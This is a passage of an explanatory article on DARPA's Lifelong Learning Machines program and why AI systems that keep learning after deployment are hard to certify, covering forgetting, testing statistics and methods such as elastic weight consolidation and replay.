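# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program and the assurance of systems that keep learning after fielding

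## The DARPA program and the problem of certifying a system that changes

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the US Defense Department. DARPA announced the program in March 2017, and it ended in 2022. It paid for work on AI systems that keep learning while in use. These systems learn one task after another, remember how to do the earlier ones, and use what they learned from them to learn new ones. Researchers call this lifelong learning, and "continual learning" mostly means the same thing.

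A system that keeps learning after fielding is hard to certify because the people who approve aircraft, medical devices or weapons rely heavily on tests, and a test result applies only to the version tested. If a car's driving software rewrites itself on the road, the results on file are for an earlier version. DARPA saw the problem early and included safety limits in the program's aims, though the later evaluation of the program covered them much less.

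### Trained models, freezing and forgetting

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Write it as y = f(x; θ), where x is an input such as a camera image, y is an output such as a steering angle, and θ is the whole list of parameters, often millions of them. Nobody sets these by hand. Engineers run the model on examples, compute a number called the loss (L) that measures how wrong the outputs are, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

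θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the engineers stop training. If they put the model into use with θ fixed, the system is frozen, or what regulators call "locked". It still responds to new inputs, but the rule that turns inputs into outputs stays the same.

Hava Siegelmann, the computer scientist who ran L2M in its first years, thought that talk of AI "improving with experience" hid the fact that nearly all the learning happens in training, before fielding, the military term for putting a system into real use. In an interview with Federal News Network on leaving DARPA, Siegelmann distinguished the two phases and said that the experience belongs to whoever prepared the data.

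Leaving the training rule switched on can erase earlier skills, because the rule uses only the latest data. Suppose a model has learned task A and now trains on task B. Each step lowers the loss on B without accounting for the loss on A, so training overwrites parameters that A depends on whenever that helps with B. The sharp loss of earlier skill that can follow is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small neural network sums involving the number one and then sums involving two. The network learned the second set but quickly lost the ability to do the first.

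The problem persisted as networks grew. Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, reported an experiment at HRL Laboratories, one of the program's contractors, in which a network learned to predict the next frame of six Atari games, one game after another. Its loss on old games rose by 134%, but by less than 2% when the researchers mixed replays of earlier games into the training. A frozen system has complete stability, the retention of what it has learned, but no plasticity, the ability to learn more. Replay and similar methods try to balance the two.

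### What a certifier does with evidence

A certifier has to decide whether a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To show that it is, the developer often presents an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The top claim might be that a car can safely drive itself on motorways in daylight. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the car detects lane markings in rain, and each of those rests on test results, analyses and design records. The certifier checks whether the evidence is sound and whether the narrower claims together justify the top claim.

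Much of certification assumes, though people rarely write it down, that the version in service is the version that was tested. Anyone can check this for a frozen system by comparing the installed file with the tested one. A system that learns in use no longer matches the tested file after its first parameter update, so someone has to make a new argument that the old test results still apply.

Refusing to certify any system that keeps learning may not be safe either. In *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, slides presented in July 2018, Siegelmann argued against freezing systems because no preparation covers every eventuality and a frozen system has no easy way to learn from its errors. At the workshop documented in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), Aswin Raghavan of the research institute SRI International compared a machine learning component with an F-16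 airframe, which has a life of 8,000 flight hours. Raghavan's slide gave the component's lifetime as question marks and the word "unpredictable", because data drift or a failed sensor can make it stop working without warning. A certifier who approves a frozen system is therefore also relying on conditions in the field staying close to those in the tests.

### From announcement to completion

DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), dated 16 March, introduced L2M as a four-year program managed by Siegelmann. The program responded to a practical problem with learning systems, which had to be taken out of service and retrained to handle a new kind of situation. Siegelmann called this "just not scalable". The formal call for proposals followed on 12 April, according to Mishory's *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (2017). FedScoop's *DARPA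 wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’* reported that proposals were due on 21 June and that DARPA hoped to start work on 1 November. Contracts seem to have started some months late. SRI received its award on 29 January 2018, according to SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018), and Teledyne Scientific, another participant, began its contract on 23 March. This probably explains why some later accounts give 2018 as the program's first year.

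The program had two technical areas. Teams in the first built complete learning systems and their components. Teams in the second studied how living things learn so that they could turn the mechanisms into algorithms. DARPA was also interested in learning in organisms without brains.

DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) names groups with widely different approaches. The University of California, Irvine, proposed to study the division of memory between the hippocampus and cortex. Tufts University looked at regeneration in animals such as salamanders as a model for robots that alter their own structure. The University of Wyoming wanted a system that uses context to select and recombine stored pieces of memory. At Columbia University, Hod Lipson's team had already trained a neural network to reproduce itself, which is difficult because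 the target changes as the network learns.

L2M supported 30 groups by the following spring, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019). The featured result was a robotic limb with animal-like tendons, built at the University of Southern California, that could learn a walking task after five minutes of random movement.

Public figures on L2M's funding are incomplete. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $16.1 million for L2M in fiscal year 2018 and a request for the same amount in 2019. Individual awards could be small. SRI's was $1,066,830 for Phase 1, with an option of $1,097,750 for Phase 2. Siegelmann later described L2M as one of the largest programs in both people and funding. The 2018 budget doesn't really support the funding claim, since DARPA planned to spend more that year on several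 neighboring programs, including $21 million on one for automated scientific discovery. The claim may have been true of later years.

Siegelmann moved from DARPA's microelectronics office to its information office after about two years, and returned to the University of Massachusetts after three years at DARPA. By October 2021 Ted Senator was program manager and L2M was in its second phase, which focused on practical, complete systems. The research teams combined into five "system groups" for this phase. Teledyne's group, for instance, included researchers from Irvine, from the University of California, San Diego, and from Missouri University of Science and Technology. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) lists the five groups and the simulators they worked in.

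| Lead organization | Simulator | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat, photorealistic building interiors | Robot searching indoors |
| Teledyne Scientific | AirSim, drone flight | Autonomous drone navigation |
| HRL Laboratories | CARLA, road driving | Autonomous cars and motorcycles |
| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer, first-person 3D world | Open-world exploration |
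| SRI International | StarCraft 2, strategy game | Real-time battle decisions |

All five environments are simulated. That was sensible for research, where a learner may need to crash many times, but it gives a certifier only indirect evidence of how the system would behave on a real road or in real airspace.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) evaluated the systems. The Baker paper's lead authors are APL staff, and Teledyne's final report, *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), tracks the company's progress against program metrics "as documented by APL". The laboratory also built evaluation tools, including L2Explorer and L2Metrics, a software library for computing the scores. Both appear on Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Machines* page. The evaluators treated each system as a black box and did not try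 to name a winner. They and the research teams decided together what to measure. This seems fine for a research program, and it probably produced better measures, but a certifier would normally want the people who set a test to be more independent of the people whose systems are tested.

Teledyne's contract ended on 31 March 2022. DARPA's program page, *L2M*, now labels the program "complete" but gives no end date. Some of the work was fairly close to use by then. At the 2021 workshop, Mario Aguilar-Simon of Teledyne rated the company's object-recognition system at 5 to 6 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in operation. The company was testing the system in a commercial setting and preparing to try it on a real drone, the SkyRaider.

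### Safety among the aims

DARPA planned for assurance from the program's first announcement. The systems were to learn from new situations while staying within predetermined limits "that the system cannot override". DARPA also asked the first technical area for techniques to monitor a learning system's behavior, limit how far it can adapt, and intervene in its functions. A certifier would want all three, because someone must be able to tell whether a limit has held and intervene to prevent an accident if it has not.

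Siegelmann's July 2018 slides turned the aims into five core capabilities of an L2M system:

1. Continual learning: learning during operation, from data that do not arrive as a well-mixed random sample.
2. Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances: applying old skills to new situations without forgetting the earlier tasks.
3. Goal-driven perception: choosing which input signals to attend to according to the mission.
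4. Selective plasticity: balancing stability against plasticity, and knowing when to learn.
5. Safety and monitoring: making sure that the system still behaves correctly as it goes on changing.

The fifth is roughly the problem a certifier faces. It also differs in kind from the other four, because a developer can show that a system learns by running it and watching, but "correct behavior" in a system that keeps changing includes the behavior of versions that do not exist yet.

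DARPA's statements used the word "safety" in two easily confused senses. The first is that learning makes a system safer, as when a car that has driven on snow handles snow better. Siegelmann mostly meant this in the Federal News Network interview, where the safety issue that L2M was to solve was the brittleness of frozen AI. The second is whether the learning itself might teach the car something dangerous. Success at the first does little for the second, because the same updates that steadily improve a car's driving on snow could make it worse at noticing cyclists.

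The second sense became less prominent as the program went on. In March 2019 Siegelmann still described the prime objective as systems that learn continuously and "are subject to safety limits". But when DARPA described L2M's research areas to Congress in the February 2018 budget, it listed learning from field data, learning without forgetting and the use of context, and did not mention limits or monitoring. Baker and colleagues gave three conditions that they called necessary and sufficient for a system to be a lifelong learner: it must learn continuously from a changing stream of tasks, carry skill over from one task to another, and keep going for an arbitrarily long time on limited resources. These conditions clearly include Siegelmann's first two capabilities but omit the fifth, so a system with no limits on what it may learn could meet all three.

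The laboratories still worked on safety. In HRL's driving system, two of the eleven components had the stated purpose of adapting safely to new tasks, one through built-in reflexes and the other through "instincts" learned before deployment. Pilly's 2021 slides paired safe adaptation with its own measure, "learn burn", but the five scores on the results slide do not include it.

### Four ways to field a system that learns

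Developers can use learning without accepting all of its risks. They can choose among four arrangements, which differ in the check a change must pass before it affects the system's behavior.

If a system never changes after fielding, its test evidence holds only while conditions resemble those of the tests, which sometimes isn't very long. Siegelmann's example was game-playing AI, which does very well when the screen looks exactly as it did in training but may fail if the brightness changes slightly.

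Perhaps more commonly, a frozen system receives periodic updates. Pilly described how developers of self-driving cars were doing this in 2019. When a car encounters something unexpected, which may end in a handover to the driver or in a crash, it logs what led up to the event and sends the log to the cloud. Engineers retrain the base model, test and verify all its core capabilities, and send the fleet a software update several weeks after the event. This cycle suits certifiers because every version on the road has been through the full set of tests. In 2019 HRL's researchers called it unsustainable without automated continual learning, and by 2021 they were calling it "unacceptable" on a slide. They objected because the fleet keeps making the same mistake for weeks, and because developers must store data for all the old conditions and retrain on it. Part of the delay, however, comes from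 the testing that protects the public.

Learning in use behind a gate is meant to keep that step while removing most of the delay. The system trains a copy of its model in the field, and the copy replaces the original only if it passes a test called an update gate. SRI's L2M design for StarCraft comes close to this. In its "wake" phase, the system tackles new tasks by combining skills it already has. In its "sleep" phase, it consolidates what it has learned while trying to minimize forgetting. A gate would fit naturally at the end of each sleep phase, though Raghavan's slides do not include one there. SRI also wanted military systems to learn on board, without storing data or sending it to a data center, partly for stealth. This makes gating harder, because the gate would also have to run on board, using only the test cases the machine can carry.

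Last, a system can learn freely in use, with each change taking effect immediately. Teledyne's simulated drone worked this way. In its first demonstration, it learned to recognize from the air the sedans and vans it already knew from the ground, then learned a new class of object without supervision. In a later one, it learned to avoid obstacles by climbing until it could clear them. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that the drone kept its earlier skills throughout. Learning started whenever the drone's certainty about its own response fell below a set threshold. With no outside test, that threshold served as a gate, and to approve such a drone a certifier would have to trust its estimate of its own uncertainty in untested conditions.

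## Why test results stop applying once a system learns

Teledyne's drone matched its test record only until its first update in the air. How far the record still applied after that depends on what a test measures.

Take a car's driving software, f(x; θ₀), where θ₀ is the list of parameters at the time of testing. Testers draw situations x from some range of conditions D, such as motorway driving in daylight, run the software on them and count the failures. The number they want is

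p(θ₀, D) = the probability that f(x; θ₀) fails in a situation drawn from D

Testers can't run every situation, so they estimate the failure rate p(θ₀, D) from a sample. When the car learns something on the road, θ₀ becomes θ₁, and the car runs a different function, f(x; θ₁), with a failure rate p(θ₁, D) that nobody has estimated. If the learning works well, the new rate is probably lower, but the old results can't confirm that because they all came from the old function.

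Old test results can still help bound how often the new version fails. If the two versions behave differently in at most a fraction d of situations, then p(θ₁, D) ≤ p(θ₀, D) + d, since the new version can only fail where the old one failed or where the two differ. But someone has to establish d, and a small change in the parameters does not guarantee a small d. According to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), even benign updates can have severe unintended effects on behavior, most notably catastrophic forgetting. A mathematical proof about θ₀ also stops applying after an update, unless it covers a region of parameter values and the updates stay inside that region.

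Comparing files, the simple check for a frozen system, can also mislead. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models compressed to 4 bits, with each parameter rounded to one of sixteen codes. Its method stores new knowledge only in parameter changes that the rounding removes, so rounding the running model again gives the released codes. After the first of six tasks in a sequence, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, had fallen by 8.2 points, although the codes still matched. Liu and colleagues accept that the release's validation does not transfer to the updated model. They regard "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of computing time.

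### The rule of three and the price of daily updates

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean run becomes unlikely, usually taking 5% as the cut-off:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might wrongly conclude that the risk was zero. With 3,000 trials and no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4,600.

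Engineers use the same calculation to plan zero-failure tests. The simplest form, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains, assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. A system that learns during the test breaks this assumption. If it starts learning only after the test, the calculation is correct but describes a version no longer in use.

A developer could repeat the whole test after each update. The table gives the number of clean trials that one car would need.

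| Failure rate to rule out | Trials per version | Trials per year, weekly updates | Trials per year, daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 156,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15.6 million | 110 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 156 million | 1.1 billion |

The testing in the top row is feasible. If a simulated trial takes one minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, so three simulators could keep up with daily updates. The bottom row would need about 2,100 simulators running day and night for a single car. Safety work tends toward the bottom of the table because failures of safety-critical systems are often rare and the thresholds strict, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out.

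### Order, feedback and fleets

Testing could start earlier if developers knew in advance which version the car would become. They mostly can't know, partly because the result of learning depends on the order of experience. Take one training step on task A and one on task B. Write g for each task's gradient at the starting point and H for the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. To a good approximation, the two orders lead to

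A then B: θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The last terms differ because the second step starts where the first one ended. The gap is tiny after two steps, but it can grow over the many thousands of steps in training.

Order also made a difference at the scale of whole tasks in the L2M evaluation. Baker and colleagues describe two schedules that gave HRL's driving system equal experience of each task, either in one long block or in three shorter blocks shuffled among the other tasks. With long blocks, the system scored 2.49 times as high as single-task experts with similar training. With shuffled blocks, it scored 1.85 times as high, a statistically significant drop. HRL used three driving tasks with two variants each, so there were 720 possible orders for the long blocks and more than 370 million for the shuffled ones. The team ran 33 lifetimes with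 long blocks and 30 with shuffled blocks. Experience on real roads doesn't fall into just six kinds, so the number of possible histories is far larger.

The system's own actions then shape what it learns next. A car that has a near miss while turning across traffic might learn to choose routes that avoid such turns. It would stop collecting examples of them, and training on other situations may gradually overwrite whatever skill it had. Its record would show no problem until a road closure forced it to make the turn. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of loop in systems that learn to predict their surroundings, where an error changes the prediction, then the plan, the action and finally the data for the next round of learning. Feedback can correct a mistake, but unrepresentative feedback can make it persist. Feedback also undermines the rule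 of three, which assumes independent trials, because one outcome influences the next.

Test results are even less useful when each vehicle in a fleet learns separately, because they can no longer be pooled. Suppose 50 identical frozen cars each complete 60 drives without a failure. Their owner can treat the results as 3,000 trials of one function and claim a failure rate below 0.1%. If the cars learn on their own, they become 50 different functions with 60 trials each, and the limit for any one car rises to about 5%. Even that limit is optimistic, because a car that learns daily may have gone through several versions in 60 drives. Sharing updates across the fleet would let the owner pool results again, but it would also spread one car's bad update to all the others.

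### The testing step that on-board learning removes

In 2019, Pilly described an update cycle in which engineers retrain the model centrally and test it before updating the fleet. This cycle avoids most of these difficulties because engineers control the order and mix of the training data, the model can't influence its own training between the test and the release, and every car receives the same version.

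Pilly's last slide showed what HRL hoped would replace this cycle, an "attentive car when driving" and a "dreaming car when parked". The parked car would replay its experiences to consolidate them, much as the program's researchers believed sleeping animals do. The slide shows no test between this replay and the next drive, perhaps only because the talk was about learning methods. A developer could add one. Without it, moving learning onto the vehicle would remove both the cycle's delay and its check.

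The pressure to speed up certification is strongest in defense. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defense systems that depend on frequent software changes, warns that recertifying from scratch after every patch is too slow for weekly updates. It recommends tools that generate a new, timestamped assurance record with each patch, so that authorities can follow what changed and why. Such a record would help a certifier decide what to retest, but a learning system may change a million parameters at once, with no engineer's reason for any of the changes.

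### Certifying the learner instead of the model

Supporters of lifelong learning reasonably reply that the rule that changes the parameters stays fixed. A certifier could therefore approve the learner, meaning the starting parameters together with the learning rule, and treat each lifetime, from fielding to retirement, as one trial. A trial fails if the system ever does anything unsafe. After 3,000 lifetimes without a failure, the rule of three again gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of lifetimes contain one.

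Sampling lifetimes is statistically sound. It accounts for order, because each lifetime can present experience in a different sequence, and for feedback, provided the simulator responds to what the system does. The resulting claim is also much stronger than a per-drive failure rate. A car that makes ten drives a day and fails on 0.1% of them will fail three or four times a year, whereas the lifetime claim allows at most about one car in a thousand to fail at all. If a lifetime lasts a year, the developer has to simulate about 11 million drives, but only once, before fielding.

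L2M's evaluators also sampled lifetimes, but to estimate a system's average score. Baker and colleagues recommended at least 11 lifetimes, enough to estimate that average to within one standard deviation, and warned that this was probably too few. It is much too few for a safety claim, because 11 lifetimes without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above 24%. HRL ran 33 lifetimes. Even if none of them had included an unsafe event, which the team was not counting, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 9%. The scores for retention and transfer also came from test blocks in which the system was frozen, so they would not reflect a failure that happened while it was learning.

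Lifetime sampling works when experience in the field resembles the lifetimes in the sample. It might work for a hospital pump that adjusts one dose to one patient over a week. The pump's lifetime is short, little about it changes, and the maker may have records of thousands of patients from which to build realistic simulations. A car that learns for ten years is a much harder case. Siegelmann argues for learning in use because no preparation covers every eventuality. The same problem limits lifetime sampling, since developers who can't foresee what to train for can't build test lifetimes around it either. The method therefore suits systems that adapt to familiar kinds of variation, and it is weakest for the unforeseen events that motivated the program.

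Sampled lifetimes must also be long enough to show whether a system learns differently as it ages. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls for testing new learning at progressively later stages, because accumulated changes from earlier learning can leave a system less able to adapt. In one six-task run by Liu and colleagues, the model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned on every earlier task, but its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 at the start of the sequence to 0.376 by the end. A trial that stopped after one or two tasks would have missed most of the decline.

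### Why a good average does not bound the worst moment

Theorists can sometimes prove things about a whole course of learning without running it. Their usual measure is regret, the total shortfall of the learner compared with the best policy it could have followed from the start. For safety they add up violations in a similar way. Let v_k be the amount by which the learner exceeds a safety limit in episode k, with a negative value when it stays below the limit. There are two ways to total these over K episodes:

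Σ v_k, or Σ max(0, v_k)

In the first sum, good episodes offset bad ones. If a car goes 20 km/h over the limit on Monday and 20 under on Tuesday, the first sum gives zero, while the second correctly gives 20. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) draws this distinction and calls the offsetting "error cancellations". In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues found that every known regret bound for the leading family of algorithms allowed cancellations. Such bounds guarantee safety for the final policy but not during learning. Müller and colleagues then proved the first bound for that family that does not allow cancellations.

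This is progress, but a certifier needs more. Suppose a proof limits the second sum to √K. Over 10,000 drives, the total violation can then be at most 100, which is an average of 0.01 per drive, and the limit on the average shrinks as the car drives more. Those 10,000 drives could still include 100 with a violation of one unit each, or one with a violation of 100. If a violation of one unit is enough to kill someone, a small average doesn't show that the car is safe.

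Experiments suggest that temporary drops in accuracy like this are common in systems that keep learning. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained a network on 100 classes of image, five at a time, while replaying stored examples of the old classes. After the last group, average accuracy over all the classes was 32.9%. They also tested the network after every training step and recorded its lowest accuracy on each earlier group. These lows averaged 0.5%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy collapsed when a new group arrived and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. When they tested only every 1,000 steps, the measured lows averaged 3.6%, so infrequent testing understated how far accuracy fell. They also warned that an adversary who controls the incoming data could trigger such a drop on purpose.

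The drop also occurs when the system's memory of old examples is not limited. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole in three tasks with the same physics, changing only how the agent's sensors encoded the scene. The agents could keep practicing every earlier task. Averaged over 50 runs, all four learning algorithms still showed a sharp drop on earlier tasks after at least one change of task, followed by partial or complete recovery. Pusch and colleagues conclude that training on all the tasks together does not by itself prevent the drop, because the path the parameters take between two good settings also matters.

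The dip does no harm if a copy of the model trains behind an update gate and recovers before it takes control. But if each change takes effect immediately, the car is on the road during the dip. A certifier who samples lifetimes would therefore have to check behavior throughout each one, including the first moments after conditions change, when the system is learning fastest and is probably least reliable.

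### The risk of freezing

The failure rate p(θ₀, D) depends on the system's parameters θ₀ and its operating conditions D. Freezing the system fixes the parameters, but the conditions can still change. Suppose a car with frozen parameters passes 3,000 summer drives and is certified to have a failure rate below 0.1%. In winter, one drive in ten is on snow, and the car fails on 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the certified limit.

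Less visible changes can also make test results stop applying. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a claim that a system is safe to use "can lapse without an obvious failure" after ordinary events, such as when a sensor is recalibrated or new users arrive. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider it a poor match to certify systems whose surroundings and components change based only on a snapshot before deployment. Some owners can't freeze their systems even if they want to. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications rely on another company's model, which the supplier may update without notice.

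A certifier who insists on freezing a system also accepts a risk, and where conditions change quickly, it may be larger than the risk of letting the system keep learning. A military drone that can't adapt to a new kind of jamming may be more dangerous to its own side than one that sometimes learns the wrong lesson. HRL's complaint about the weeks of delay is also fair, since people can be hurt before an update fixes a known fault.

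On its first snowy drive, however, a learning car has the same parameters as a frozen one and is just as likely to fail. Learning may shorten the period of danger but can't remove it. A frozen system is also easier to supervise. Its operators can watch for conditions outside the tested range and take it out of service, investigators can rerun the exact version that crashed, and every car in the fleet supplies evidence about the same function. When the car learns, both θ and D change, so it is hard to tell which caused a change in behavior.

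A reasonable response is to give test evidence an expiry date whether or not the system learns. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives evidence a validity period and calls for a review when the period ends or a declared dependency changes, whichever comes first. A car's dependencies might include the season, the sensors and the region. If the car keeps learning, they would also have to include its parameters, so every update would trigger a review.

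*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis after each safety-relevant change, with targeted tests for minor changes and a fuller evaluation for changes to core behavior. Engineers can usually tell a minor change from a core one when they wrote it themselves. But they can't classify a learned update by how much the parameters changed or which task the system was practicing, because the update may have damaged a skill that wasn't being trained.

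## Choosing a learning method that keeps old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because tasks share parameters. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* lists larger networks, sparser activity and mixing old examples with new ones as ways to reduce this overlap. L2M's teams tried versions of all three, along with methods that control when the system learns.

Researchers usually compare methods for keeping old skills by how much skill a system retains on average. A certifier would find d more useful, the fraction of situations in which the updated system behaves differently from the tested one. None of L2M's five measures captures d, because two versions can get the same score but fail in different situations. Most of the program's methods discourage changes in behavior without setting any limit on them.

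### Penalties on changing important weights

When L2M began, the method to beat was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Its designers drew on evidence that the brain may protect old knowledge by making some connections harder to change. The equivalent in a neural network is a weight, the kind of parameter that sets the strength of a connection. After task A, EWC gives each weight an importance F_i. During training on task B, it then minimizes a loss with an extra term, written out in *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021):

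L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of the weight after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Take a network with two weights, a and b, that both equal 1 after the old task. Let their importances be 98 and 2, let λ be 1, and let the new task's loss be (a − 3)² + (b − 3)². Without a penalty, training would move both weights to 3. With it, training minimizes

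(a − 3)² + (b − 3)² + 49(a − 1)² + (b − 1)²

Setting the slope to zero for each weight gives 100a = 104 and 4b = 8, so a settles at 1.04 and b at 2. The important weight, a, barely moves, while b moves halfway. As a result, the new task's loss falls from 8 to only 4.84, when it could have reached zero.

The penalty acts like a spring that stretches further under a stronger pull. If the new task's loss were a hundred times as large, the important weight, a, would settle at 2.34, two-thirds of the way from its old value to 3, and b would settle at 2.98. The formula doesn't limit how far a weight can move or how much old behavior can be lost. *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* points out that EWC settles on a compromise when no set of weights suits both tasks.

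The penalty is also only a rough estimate of how much behavior has changed. HRL's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), derives it from a method that keeps old examples. During new training, that method compares the network's output probabilities on those examples with the original network's, using a standard measure of difference called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. EWC replaces the comparison with an approximation that needs no old examples:

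divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

In this formula, δ is the list of weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each pair of weights. The approximation holds only when δ is small. F would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries can make the divergence look much smaller than it is. Suppose an old skill depends on the sum of 1,000 weights, and new training nudges all of them equally in the same direction. The nudges add up, making the divergence 1,000 times the estimate from the diagonal alone. F is also an average over the old task's data, so a weight that matters only for recognizing a cyclist at night, in one image out of 10,000, may get such a low importance that new training can move it almost freely.

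EWC still works fairly well on average. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated it, in a paper with the same title as the original, on images of handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels shuffled. They found that EWC led to much less forgetting than plain training but was slightly worse at learning new tasks.

HRL's own penalty, Sliced Cramer Preservation, has the same spring-like form but calculates importance differently. Pilly argues that EWC is too strict because it resists any change in the output for an old example, even a harmless one, which uses up the network's capacity to learn. Sliced Cramer Preservation instead protects the overall distribution of outputs at a chosen layer. To compare two distributions in many dimensions, it projects both onto lines in random directions and measures the gap between their cumulative curves on each line. Pilly reports about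 25% less forgetting than with EWC and a related method called Memory Aware Synapses, and about 30% better performance on new tasks. Some of the evidence is thin because the team tried only a coarse set of penalty strengths and ran one of the image comparisons just once per method.

A certifier might prefer the stricter target because the penalty doesn't directly protect the correctness of each answer. If a network swapped its outputs for two equally common road signs, it would misread both, but the distribution of its outputs would stay the same. The penalty doesn't push the network toward such a swap, and it still holds weights near their old values.

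HRL also tested an improved version of its penalty by removing it from the full system. On driving tasks, this did no detectable harm to performance maintenance, a score where zero means no change since a task was first learned. The score was −0.24 with the penalty and 1.33 without it. In later tests on 18 task variants in small grid worlds, removing the penalty lowered the score from −5.18 to −40.98. Pilly attributes the difference to tuning and suggests that retention may be best at moderate stiffness, because very stiff later layers push changes into earlier ones. A certifier should therefore be wary when the evidence for such a component comes from a different system.

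### Replaying old experience

The simplest form of replay stores real examples of old tasks, but the store grows with every task. Several L2M teams instead trained a generator to imitate past experience.

HRL called its version the Self-Preserving World Model. One network compresses each video frame, and a second, the world model, learns to predict what happens next. Before a new task, the system copies the world model. The copy starts from random points in the compressed space and produces simulated sequences of old experience. The original then trains on these simulated sequences mixed with real ones from the new task. Nobody has to mark where one task ends and the next begins.

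In an experiment with three Atari games, replay clearly preserved the world model's predictions. The benefit was weaker for the agent that used the model to play. Replay helped it keep more of its reward in River Raid but made no significant difference in Crazy Climber, and in Tutankham the agent generally earned no reward in the first place. Good predictions about an old task are therefore only weak evidence that the system can still perform it. In a six-game sequence, replay also covered the games unevenly, and those that appeared less often in the simulated experience tended to be retained less well (rank correlation −0.58).

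SRI built its replay on the Eigentask framework, which Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) describe in *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*. It divides experience among several pairs of networks. In each pair, a generator imitates one kind of input and a "skill" chooses the outputs for it. The system compares a new input with what each generator has learned to produce, and favors the skill whose generator matches best. While awake, the system collects new experience in a buffer. When the buffer is full it sleeps, which involves four steps:

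1. It copies itself.
2. It draws imitations of old experience from the copy.
3. It trains on these together with the contents of the buffer.
4. It empties the buffer.

*Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups SRI's later replay method with others modeled on the transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the cortex.

Generators with little training produce noise, so SRI's system discards any imitation that the paired skill can't classify with enough confidence. It also balances the number of examples per label. Raghavan and colleagues found both steps critical to accuracy. But the confidence filter may have a drawback that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Imitations of old situations that were always hard for the skill to classify are the most likely to fall below the threshold, so the system could stop rehearsing those situations, which are often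 the ones a certifier cares about most.

Generated experience can also drift, because each generator learns partly from the previous one's output. If every sleep phase lost 1% of the remaining detail, about 37% of the original detail would be left after 100 phases. Pilly observed only a small loss per task but noted that it could accumulate over hundreds of tasks. More replay doesn't necessarily help. With the penalty switched off, HRL's driving system scored 1.33 on performance maintenance with the normal amount of generated replay and −3.31 with ten times that amount, although the trend was statistically weak. Pilly tentatively concluded that real examples are better for retention and generated ones are better for transfer to new tasks.

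Real examples are also easier to certify, because an engineer can inspect them and make sure they include rare, dangerous situations. But examples used in training can't serve as an independent test of the result, so the developer needs a second set. Even unlimited practice on old tasks does not prevent the brief drops in skill that Pusch and colleagues found after a change of task.

### Separating skills inside the network

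The University of Pennsylvania's group relied on factorized networks, which build the weights for each task from a shared library and a small set of task-specific numbers. In the simplest version,

θ_t = L s_t

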